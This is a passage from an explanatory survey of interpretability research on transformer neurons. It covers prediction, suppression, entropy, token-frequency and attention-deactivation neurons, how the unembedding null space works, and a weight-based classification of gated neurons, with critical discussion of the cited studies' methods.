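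A third complication is that tokens the model hardly ever saw in training can have extremely long vectors, which give them extreme entries in the projection. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, had to exclude such tokens because their search for high kurtosis kept returning them. Gurnee and colleagues compute their statistics from cosines instead of dot products, which removes the effect of vector length.

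Some independent evidence suggests that high kurtosis is a sign of a coherent concept. Avrahamy and colleagues studied neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had singled out because each promotes one concept, and because ablating them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about it. Compared with random neurons from the same layers, the median concept neuron ranked at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama and the 95th in OLMo. They also followed a later OLMo model through training and found that kurtosis rose sharply early on, so the model learns it. However, the earlier researchers had partly chosen their neurons for clear vocabulary projections, which accounts for some of the agreement.

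The test works for anything that writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, not just neurons. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies the same definitions to the output matrices of attention heads.

### Where the families occur

In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that promotes whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Another suppresses tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't, which makes the model more likely to predict the start of a new word. Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single digits. Several neurons often act on the same set of tokens. In the later layers, almost all the neurons with close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds belonged to one of the three families.

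The researchers then computed the statistics for every neuron in five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random seed. Prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the midpoint of the network. At the very end, suppression neurons abruptly became far more common than prediction neurons. This pattern was very similar across the five models.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have caused the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

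### Suppression neurons that fire before the words they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is especially active just before a token such as "1970", although one would expect it to fire when a year would be wrong.

Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. Suppression could then help by correcting a probability that is too high. For example, suppose years make up 1% of all tokens, and a suppression neuron fires only in contexts where a year follows 40% of the time, which is 40 times the usual rate. If the earlier layers have already given years a probability of 60% in those contexts, lowering the logit of every year by 0.81 brings it down to the correct 40%. This makes the prediction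 worse when a year does follow, but better on average.

Models also have many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an "ensemble hypothesis", in which each neuron makes an imperfect estimate of, for example, whether a year comes next, and the model adds the estimates up. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average of four equally noisy estimates has half the error of one. Suppression neurons would then keep the total from going too high.

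Lad, Lee and colleagues tested this idea in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They collected 24-token passages, half of them followed by a token ending in "-ing", and chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL that promote or suppress such tokens. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to tell from the neurons' activations whether "-ing" came next. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and probes on some of them did about as well as the model itself. This fits the observation about years, since a neuron can only be a good sign of "-ing" if it fires when "-ing" is likely. Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, and probes on groups of prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy.

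The improvement with more neurons is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier usually does better with more inputs, whether or not the model combines them in the same way. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the probe was trained to make a single yes-or-no prediction, while the model assigns probabilities across its whole vocabulary.

Nobody has shown that the neurons make independent errors, which is the central claim of the ensemble hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues found that very few neurons have exactly the same weights. An ensemble would need such differences, but two neurons could also differ because they respond to the same common feature and to different rare ones.

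The calibration part of the account also has a simpler alternative. A suppression neuron might just detect the "year" direction that prediction neurons have written to the residual stream and subtract some of it. It would then fire before years whether or not the subtraction made the probabilities more accurate. To distinguish these explanations, one could ablate all the suppression neurons for years and check whether the model becomes overconfident about years in particular. Gurnee and colleagues didn't run this test.

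Results for whole layers are mixed. Lad and colleagues estimated the prediction at each layer by applying the unembedding early (the logit lens), and found that in some Pythia models it became less certain in the final layers, as would be expected if late neurons reduce overconfidence. But they also cite work in which models moved from the correct token to a wrong one in the last layers, and in which pruning those layers improved performance, so late suppression evidently does not always correct a prediction.

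### Four stages of inference

The shift from prediction to suppression neurons is part of a broader account of what happens at each depth of a model. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at picking the next token. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, but deleting or moving the first layer ruined the output of every model, and in some models changing the last layer was nearly as bad. The researchers proposed that a model works through four stages.

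| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | work out meaning from context | probes for meaning improve, but the prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | turn meaning into candidate next tokens | prediction neurons appear and the prediction narrows |
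| Residual sharpening | remove features that are no longer useful | suppression neurons take over and feed-forward layers write larger vectors |

The evidence for the second stage comes from a probe that reads the residual stream and predicts whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Even the peaks were well below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Meanwhile, the next-token predictions shown by the logit lens still didn't strongly favor any token. The residual stream apparently held some information about the word's meaning that the model had not yet used to choose a next token.

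From about the model's midpoint, the intermediate prediction moved steadily towards the final one, and prediction neurons became more common over the same layers. They peaked at around 85% of the model's depth, after which suppression neurons outnumbered them. Lad and colleagues report this order for 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The proportions vary a lot between models. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of some layers and suppression neurons 25%, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

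Two things weaken the link between the neurons and the stages. First, the logit lens and the neuron test both rely on the unembedding. If the first half of a model represents upcoming tokens in other directions, the lens will show no prediction there and the test will find no prediction neurons, even if the model is already making progress towards a prediction. The two curves would then rise together where the model switches to the unembedding's directions. Second, predictions keep moving towards their final form after prediction neurons become rarer, and in some Pythia models they do so faster. Lad and colleagues infer that another mechanism takes over, and suggest suppression neurons. They also warn that averages over a million tokens may hide differences between kinds of token.

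The version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* published at NeurIPS 2025 (Lad et al., 2025) renames the last stage "residual calibration". The new name suits the Pythia results better, since a prediction that becomes less certain has not been sharpened. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) finds similar stages in models that predict missing entries in tables of data. In the last stage, the models' confidence keeps changing after their accuracy has levelled off.

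### Models that reuse their layers

In an ordinary model, a layer's position in the network determines its distance from the output. Looped models run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so a layer in that block is at a different distance from the output on each pass. Some looped models also have opening layers, called a prelude, and closing layers, called a coda, which run only once.

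Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and found that they were distributed across depth in much the same way as in ordinary models. In most of the looped models, both families are mainly in the coda. The exception is Ouro, which has no prelude or coda. All 24 of its layers belong to the repeated block, which ran four times during training, so its prediction and suppression neurons are in that block.

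Ouro's neurons therefore push the stream towards particular next tokens in every loop, even when more loops remain. Blayney and colleagues saw the effect when they used the logit lens to decode answers to multiple-choice science questions from the stream at each layer. Accuracy was high at the end of one loop, fell in the early layers of the next and then recovered. The early layers seem to turn the unfinished prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use.

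This suggests that prediction neurons develop wherever a model has to prepare for output. Ouro's training fits that explanation, because its loss is a sum over the loops, so each loop has to end with a usable prediction. Some of the other looped models are weaker evidence, because other researchers converted them from existing models, such as Llama 3.2, and their codas may have kept the neurons of the original final layers. Ouro and Parcae, another model in the study, learned their arrangement from scratch.

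The counts can't show whether the neurons behave differently from one loop to the next. Each neuron is labeled by its output weights, which are the same in every loop, so its label stays the same even if it fires only in the last one. For this reason, Blayney and colleagues treat the counts as secondary and base most of their analysis on measures that depend on the input.

### Where the projection misleads

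The labels "prediction" and "suppression" assume that a neuron's activation is positive whenever it has a large effect on the output. This holds for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, whose neurons are not gated. But Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated neuron can also have a large negative activation, which subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. A gated neuron with high kurtosis and positive skew might therefore promote years after the word "in" and suppress them elsewhere.

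The sign of a gated neuron's skew is also close to arbitrary, because flipping the signs of its input and output weights together reverses the skew without changing what the neuron does. Both versions of the neuron are equally likely at random initialization, and standard training affects them in the same way. The test should therefore find about as many "suppression" as "prediction" neurons at every depth of a gated model, regardless of what the neurons do.

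Five of the 16 models in Lad and colleagues' study, the Llama and Qwen models, are gated, and so is the looped model based on Llama. In these models, the combined number of prediction and suppression neurons is still meaningful, because reversing the signs doesn't affect kurtosis. The separate count for each type is meaningful only if someone also records the usual sign of each neuron's activation. That requires running the model on text, and not having to do so is the method's main convenience. The late switch to suppression neurons is therefore well supported in GPT-2 and Pythia, but much less so in the gated designs that most current models use.

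The projection also leaves out the effects of any later layers and of the final normalisation, through which entropy neurons work. The activation patching on the " an" neuron included both effects because it measured the change in the model's actual output, but that neuron has only four layers after it. For a neuron in the first few layers, the projection may show a clear set of tokens that the neuron never promotes in the model's output.

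A neuron that fails the test may still promote or suppress particular words. Avrahamy and colleagues suspected that many neurons with low kurtosis mix several sets of tokens. Their method, ROTATE, searches for vectors close to a neuron's weight vector but with much higher kurtosis. Each time it finds one, it masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector.

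To check the results, the researchers had a language model describe each component and write some texts that fit the description and some that didn't. A component passed if the neuron fired more strongly on the texts that fit. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of components passed, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, 47% passed in layer 18 and 46% in layer 4, compared with baselines of 24% and 17%.

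These tests show that a neuron can respond to particular sets of words even when its projection as a whole has no obvious theme. Counts based on kurtosis pick out neurons in which one set of words dominates, and probably miss many that act on several sets. The tests used the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron fires, so they don't show how early neurons affect the prediction.

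## Neurons that adjust confidence or switch off attention

Some neurons have almost flat vocabulary projections but still affect the prediction through another part of the model. Entropy neurons change the divisor in the final normalisation, which makes the whole prediction more or less confident. Attention deactivation neurons push an attention head towards a token that carries almost no information, so the head contributes little. Token frequency neurons change token scores directly, but they change so many at once that the tests for prediction and suppression neurons don't detect them.

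### A large neuron with almost no effect on the logits

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights probably does something useful enough to outweigh the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights in GPT2-medium. Most of them just fired on the marker that opens every text. The fifteenth largest, neuron 945 in layer 23 (23.945 for short), was stranger because its vocabulary projection had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. It changed all the logits by nearly the same amount, and adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the softmax output. Layer 23 is also the last layer, so no later layer could use the neuron's output.

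To find out what the neuron did, the researchers fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. As the activation rose, the divisor in the final normalisation grew dramatically, as did the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. The rank of the correct token barely changed. The loss improved when the model had been too confident and worsened when it had not been confident enough.

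Neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier, is nearly the opposite of 23.945. It also has large weights, and the cosine between the two neurons' output weights is −0.886. Raising its activation shrank the divisor and lowered the entropy. GPT2-small had an even more pronounced pair.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) credits Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov with noticing such neurons earlier, in 2023. Katz and Belinkov speculated that the neurons add a constant bias to the stream, but didn't connect them with entropy.

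### How a longer vector flattens the prediction

The mechanism has five steps:

1. The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. The stream vector gets longer, although the part of it that determines the logits is the same as before.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a number proportional to its length, and that number is now larger.
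4. The part that the unembedding reads therefore shrinks, and all the logits shrink by the same factor.
5. Softmax turns the smaller gaps between logits into a flatter distribution.

Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits of 4 and 2, and the neuron doubles the length of the stream. The logits fall to 2 and 1. The top token's share drops from 88% to 73%, and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, but the order of the tokens stays the same. Users get the same effect when they raise a model's temperature, a setting that divides the logits before softmax to make the output more varied. (In models with full layer normalisation the match isn't quite exact, because the learned shift comes after the division and doesn't shrink.)

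A vector added at right angles to the stream must be about 1.7 times as long as the stream to double its length. A vector a tenth as long as the stream would lengthen it by only 0.5%. This helps explain why the neuron in GPT2-medium has such large weights.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, and they warned that the true mechanism may be more complicated. They didn't explain these cases, but cancellation could produce them. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 in the directions that the unembedding uses, and a component of −6 along the neuron's output direction. Its total length is then √(100 + 36), or about 11.7. If the neuron adds 6, it cancels that component, the length falls to 10, and the logits grow by 17%. The same neuron can therefore flatten one prediction and sharpen another, depending on what earlier layers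 have written. Neuron 22.2882 may also lower entropy by cancelling an existing component. Nobody seems to have checked whether this accounts for the exceptions.

### The unembedding's effective null space

These neurons use directions in the stream that have almost no direct effect on the logits. It is surprising that GPT-2 Small has such directions, because its unembedding produces far more logits than the stream has dimensions, so every direction could easily affect the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which splits the stream into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. The last dozen or so form an "effective" null space, so called because their values are not exactly zero.

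They then measured how much of a neuron's output falls into this space:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

The columns of V₀ are the null-space directions, so ρ is 1 for a neuron that writes only to them and 0 for one that writes nothing to them. The null space spans 12 of the 768 dimensions, so ρ would be about 0.12 for a random vector. Six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, chosen for their large weights and low-variance projections, all wrote almost exclusively to the null space.

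Dropout may be part of the reason the space exists. This training technique randomly zeroes parts of the residual stream, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. The researchers don't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

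Writing to the null space doesn't prove that a neuron works through normalisation. To test that, the researchers ablated each neuron, fixing it at its average activation, and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss. This is its total effect. They then repeated the ablation while holding the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that runs through the divisor is

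1 − direct effect / total effect

For example, if ablation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 when the divisor can't move, the share is 80%.

For 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect running through the divisor, and this pattern held in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. That share was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so most of the effect in those two families does not run through the divisor.

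These measures also apply to gated models such as Llama 2 because, unlike the skew test for prediction and suppression neurons, they don't depend on the sign of a neuron's weights.

### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing a divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor never changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation with a fixed number, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went so it could adapt. The finished models predict almost as well as the originals, with a loss on filtered text 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

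In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out for large weights and low-variance projections before and after removing normalisation. Their numbers differ from those of the neurons above because Gurnee and colleagues studied retrained copies of GPT-2. In the original model, fixing all three at their average activations lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, fixing them changed neither. A control model, which had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, showed a weaker version of the original effect.

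This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism. The neurons still had their weights and wrote to the null space, but they had no measurable effect once the divisor was constant. Their survival probably means little, since the model had only 500 steps of fine-tuning in which to repurpose them.

The models without normalisation were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. The disabled neurons can explain only part of this, because entropy fell by nearly 12%, about four times as much as it does when the three neurons are removed from the original model. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control and matched the entropy of the model without normalisation, but a gap of about 0.06 in loss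 remained. They suspect that attention and feed-forward layers also work less well on inputs whose size now varies more.

Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL moved its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The geometry allows either direction, so a researcher can't assume that the neurons with the flattest projections in a new model will make it more cautious.

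The same experiments show that the usual shortcut of treating the divisor as constant can cause large errors. Entropy neurons are the extreme case, but other components are affected too. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, estimates of the direct effect on the correct token's logit were off by an average of 49% of the typical effect.

### Hedging on repeated text

On ordinary text, GPT-2 Small's entropy neuron 11.2378 makes confident mistakes less severe by lowering the model's confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average, the model did slightly better where it had been right and much worse where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates strongly, which lowers the model's confidence in that prediction. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaves similarly.

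Language models can predict repeated text with high confidence because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. In the second copy, both loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then clipped each neuron's activation to its average from the first copy. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been making the model much less certain that the repetition would continue.

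In 1,000 natural passages with a repeated six-token sequence, clipping the same neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%, a much smaller effect than in the artificial setting. Another of the six, neuron 11.2870, fires mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition and raises entropy there. This makes sense because a second "Mr." in a story about Mr. Smith may introduce somebody else. Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly increased entropy in the duplicated passages, so these neurons had been lowering it.

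Neuron 11.2378, in the last layer, seems to respond mostly to a general sign that text is repeating. Forcing the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, which in effect switches it off, lowered the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text left the activation at about 8, even though the average carries no information about the particular token the head is copying. This general sign can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same average during the first copy hardly raised the activation. The induction heads also don't have an especially strong direct effect on five of the six neurons, so layers in between probably pass the signal on.

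### Do entropy neurons restrain copying?

This link with induction heads suggests that entropy neurons more broadly keep a model from copying whatever its context contains. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this idea with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They called an answer contextual if it repeated the prompt (Italy), stored if it matched the model's answer without the false statement (France), and undefined if it was neither (Spain). They then ablated the entropy neurons by fixing them at their average activations, and counted how many answers changed category. For comparison, they ablated 100 random groups of other neurons, each of the same size.

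In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons changed the category of 1.0% of answers, which was in the top 1% of results for random groups of neurons. In the other four models, ablation changed the category of 0.1% to 0.5% of answers, and the result was only around the 91st to 93rd percentile in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. If entropy neurons suppress copying, removing them should turn stored answers into contextual ones. The table gives the percentage of answers in each starting category that became contextual, with the average for random groups in brackets.

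| Model | From stored to contextual | From undefined to contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from context. Ablating these neurons caused a sizeable shift from stored to contextual answers only in Mistral. The shift in Phi-1.5 was tiny, and in the other three models ablating random neurons caused a larger one. In these four models, copying instead increased in place of undefined answers. Some of the undefined answers may have been stored knowledge in a different form. For instance, Llama-3-8B completed a sentence about the capital of Harney County with "Burns", the county seat, but its recorded stored answer was "Oregon", so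 "Burns" counted as undefined. The claim that entropy neurons suppress copying may therefore have a little more support than the first column suggests, but not much.

It is also hard to attribute any of these changes to the entropy mechanism. The models always gave their highest-scoring token as the answer, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which one is highest. The neurons are in the last layer, so they can't influence the answer through later layers. Almost any change of answer must therefore come from the small part of the neuron's output that the unembedding converts into logits. The experiment shows that this part sometimes matters, but not whether the neurons affect the model's confidence in these conflicts. Comparing the probabilities of the stored and contextual answers before and after ablation would be a better test of that.

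The results also depend heavily on the value the neurons are fixed at. In Llama-3-8B, fixing them at their average value changed 0.5% of answers, and fixing them three standard deviations above it changed 99.5%. Fixing them at their most common value changed 0.1%, which is not unusual for random groups of neurons.

### Large weights are not a reliable marker

Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons by low-variance projection and high ρ, and deliberately didn't use weight size. The selected neurons have large weights in GPT-2, but in Llama-3-8B their weights are smaller than those of the rest of the layer. A search for large weights, which led to the original discovery, would therefore have missed them. A neuron with modest weights can still lengthen the stream if it fires strongly enough, but the study doesn't report how much of these neurons' effect comes from changing the divisor, so they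 may share the geometry of entropy neurons without having the same influence.

The choice of markers affects other results. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines why models become more or less confident after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and keeping the ten with the lowest-variance projections. Base and post-trained models had mostly the same ten, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the comparison covered output weights and not activations, so the same neurons might fire more or less often after post-training. In a model like Llama-3-8B, the filter on weight size could also exclude the neurons of interest.

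### Token frequency neurons

A model that can't predict the next token from context can still do fairly well by giving each token a probability based on how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that a model could also adjust its confidence by moving its predictions towards or away from these frequencies. They looked for neurons that do this in Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count the tokens. As the model's entropy rose, its predictions tended to get closer to the token frequencies.

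They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

D = Σ p_freq · log(p_freq / p_model)

The frequency direction v is a vector in the space of logits. Each token's entry is the logarithm of its frequency minus the average log frequency across the vocabulary. Adding a positive multiple of v raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones, with the largest changes for the most common and the rarest tokens.

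The search for neurons followed the same logic as the test with the frozen divisor. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the average change in loss. They then adjusted the new logits so that their component along v was the same as before the ablation:

adjusted logits = l′ + [(l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²] v

Here l stands for the original logits and l′ for the logits after ablation. If the change in loss mostly disappears after this adjustment, the neuron acts mainly along the frequency direction. A few last-layer neurons met this criterion and also changed the divergence substantially, some by about as much as entropy neurons did.

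The best-studied one, neuron 23.417, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This is surprising because the prediction moves closer to the token frequency distribution when the neuron fires more, which would seem to require promoting common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies.

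Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model gives them probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. A neuron that subtracts 0.4 times the frequency direction changes the prediction to about 73%, 18% and 9%. This lowers the probability of the most common token and makes the prediction less confident. The divergence between the prediction and the token frequencies falls from 0.105 to 0.045.

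The neuron doesn't always have this effect. On duplicated passages in Pythia 410M, clipping it increased entropy, so the neuron had been making the model more confident there. Stolfo and colleagues note that neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small does the reverse, and suggest that different mechanisms balance each other. The label "token frequency neuron" describes the direction in which a neuron pushes the logits. Whether that push raises or lowers confidence depends on the model's existing prediction.

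They found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where about 60% of the effect was along the frequency direction. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from OpenWebText, a public recreation of that text. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons moved the prediction toward or away from the token frequencies considerably more than the token frequency neurons did.

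Two later papers study rare-token neurons, a related group that is defined differently. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) ablates last-layer neurons and measures the change in loss on rare tokens only. It finds that a small group with a disproportionate influence emerges during training, and divides this group into neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) uses a similar test but sets a different cutoff for "rare" and excludes the rarest tokens, which gave inconsistent results. Neither paper requires a neuron to act along the frequency direction, so a neuron that promoted a single group of rare technical terms could qualify as a rare-token neuron without being a token frequency neuron.

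### Neurons that switch off attention heads

An attention head uses softmax to assign weights that add up to one across the tokens available to it. The head must therefore attend to something, even when the pattern it detects is absent. Many heads put the unneeded attention on the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this behaviour, cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

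Gurnee and colleagues proposed that attending to the first token works as an off switch for a head. The first token is the same opening marker in every text, so the vector a head copies from it is constant and carries no information about the text's content. That vector is also 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, for the median head in GPT2-medium. If the two lengths are 1 and 19.4, a head that attends to a single ordinary token writes a vector of length 19.4. Moving 90% of its attention to the first token reduces that length to at most about 2.8.

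They suspected that some neurons control this switch, and scored each pair of neuron and head by

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_first

The matrix W_Q turns the stream into the head's query, the vector that the head compares with every token's key, and k_first is the first token's key. With the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, h estimates how much the neuron raises the head's score for the first token. A large positive value marks a possible attention deactivation neuron, and a large negative value marks one that could switch the head on. But the formula leaves out the neuron's effect on the head's scores for other tokens. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so a neuron that raised all of them equally would get a high h without changing the head's attention.

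The researchers therefore tested individual cases. Neuron 4.3594 had the highest score of any neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5, so they deleted its contribution from the input of that head alone. They did this at a random sample of positions in the second half of the text, since there are few tokens to attend to near the start. When the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and made its output vector longer, which shows that the neuron turns this head down. The researchers give five more examples of neurons that turn heads down or up, but they don't say how many such neurons the model has, and they didn't measure the effect on the model's predictions.

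A head that attends mostly to the first token may not be entirely "off". *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the heads that attend most to the first token consistently does little harm, as one would expect if they contributed nothing. But *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors that heads copy from the first token tend to point against those from ordinary tokens. Setting the first token's vectors to zero made the output of heads that had been writing very little drift in the direction of ordinary content. The first token seems to absorb surplus attention and also cancel the small contributions from tokens that the head attends to only weakly.

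The two findings are compatible because ablating a whole head removes both the remnants and whatever cancels them, so it does little harm whether the head was idle or cancelling. The distinction matters for the neurons because turning a head off may involve adding a small correction, which measuring only the length of the head's output would miss.

Attention to the first token also relies on the unembedding's null space. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that an early feed-forward layer in one model writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely in directions that the unembedding ignores. This vector draws attention that heads don't use on other tokens, until the last few layers erase the vector. Cancedda concluded that attracting this surplus attention is the main purpose of these directions. Entropy neurons use the same directions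 at the end of the network, so the directions can serve different purposes in the middle and last layers.

Heads can still attend strongly to the first token without the large vector. In the GPT-2 models without normalisation, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, but the share of heads that gave the token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

Some newer models have a built-in way for heads to do nothing, either a gate on the head's output or an extra "sink" parameter that takes up attention without contributing content. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though the model has a sink parameter. Neurons like 4.3594 could therefore exist in such models, but the score h would miss any that turn a head off through its gate.

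## Classifying neurons by how their output relates to their input

Most neurons fall outside the families described so far. Gerstner and Schütze estimate that the families in Gurnee and colleagues' study cover only 1% to 5% of a model's neurons. When they applied strict versions of that study's tests to OLMo-7B, 2,735 of its 352,256 neurons (0.8%) passed one.

A 2025 paper on gated neurons proposed classifying neurons by comparing the directions each one reads with the direction it writes. These directions are given by the neuron's weights, so every neuron can be classified without running the model on any text. The comparison takes less than a minute per model. By contrast, Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, needed about five days on one GPU to record how the neurons of OLMo-7B respond to 20 million tokens.

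Elhage et al. and Gurnee et al. had already looked at the cosine between input and output weights in ordinary neurons. A gated neuron has a third weight vector, so it has three cosines, one for each pair of vectors, and its output can relate to its input in more ways.

### The six classes

A gated neuron with input x adds Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze classify these neurons mainly by the cosine similarity between w_out and each of w_gate and w_in. They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

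| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | cos(w_gate, w_out), ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Only the cosine between w_in and w_out has a meaningful sign. Negating both vectors doesn't change what the neuron does or the cosine between them, but it flips the sign of each vector's cosine with the gate weights.

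To illustrate what each class does, suppose "rain", "question" and "umbrella" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the stream contains 1 unit of rain and 2 units of question. Swish(1) is 0.73 and Swish(2) is 1.76.

| Class | Gate weights | Input weights | Output weights | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | rain | rain | rain | 0.73 rain |
| Conditional enrichment | question | rain | rain | 1.76 rain |
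| Depletion | rain | rain | minus rain | −0.73 rain |
| Conditional depletion | question | rain | minus rain | −1.76 rain |
| Proportional change | rain | question | rain | 1.46 rain |
| Orthogonal output | rain | question | umbrella | 1.46 umbrella |

The conditional enrichment neuron strengthens "rain" when the text is a question. If the stream contained −1 unit of rain, the neuron would add −1.76, also pushing the rain component further from zero. The conditional depletion neuron pulls the rain component towards zero or, as in this example, past it. In the proportional change neuron, the presence of rain determines whether the neuron acts, while the question component determines how much rain it adds or removes. The orthogonal output neuron writes something that neither of its reading vectors contains, so it is the most similar to a key-value memory as usually described, in which the value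 can be unrelated to the key.

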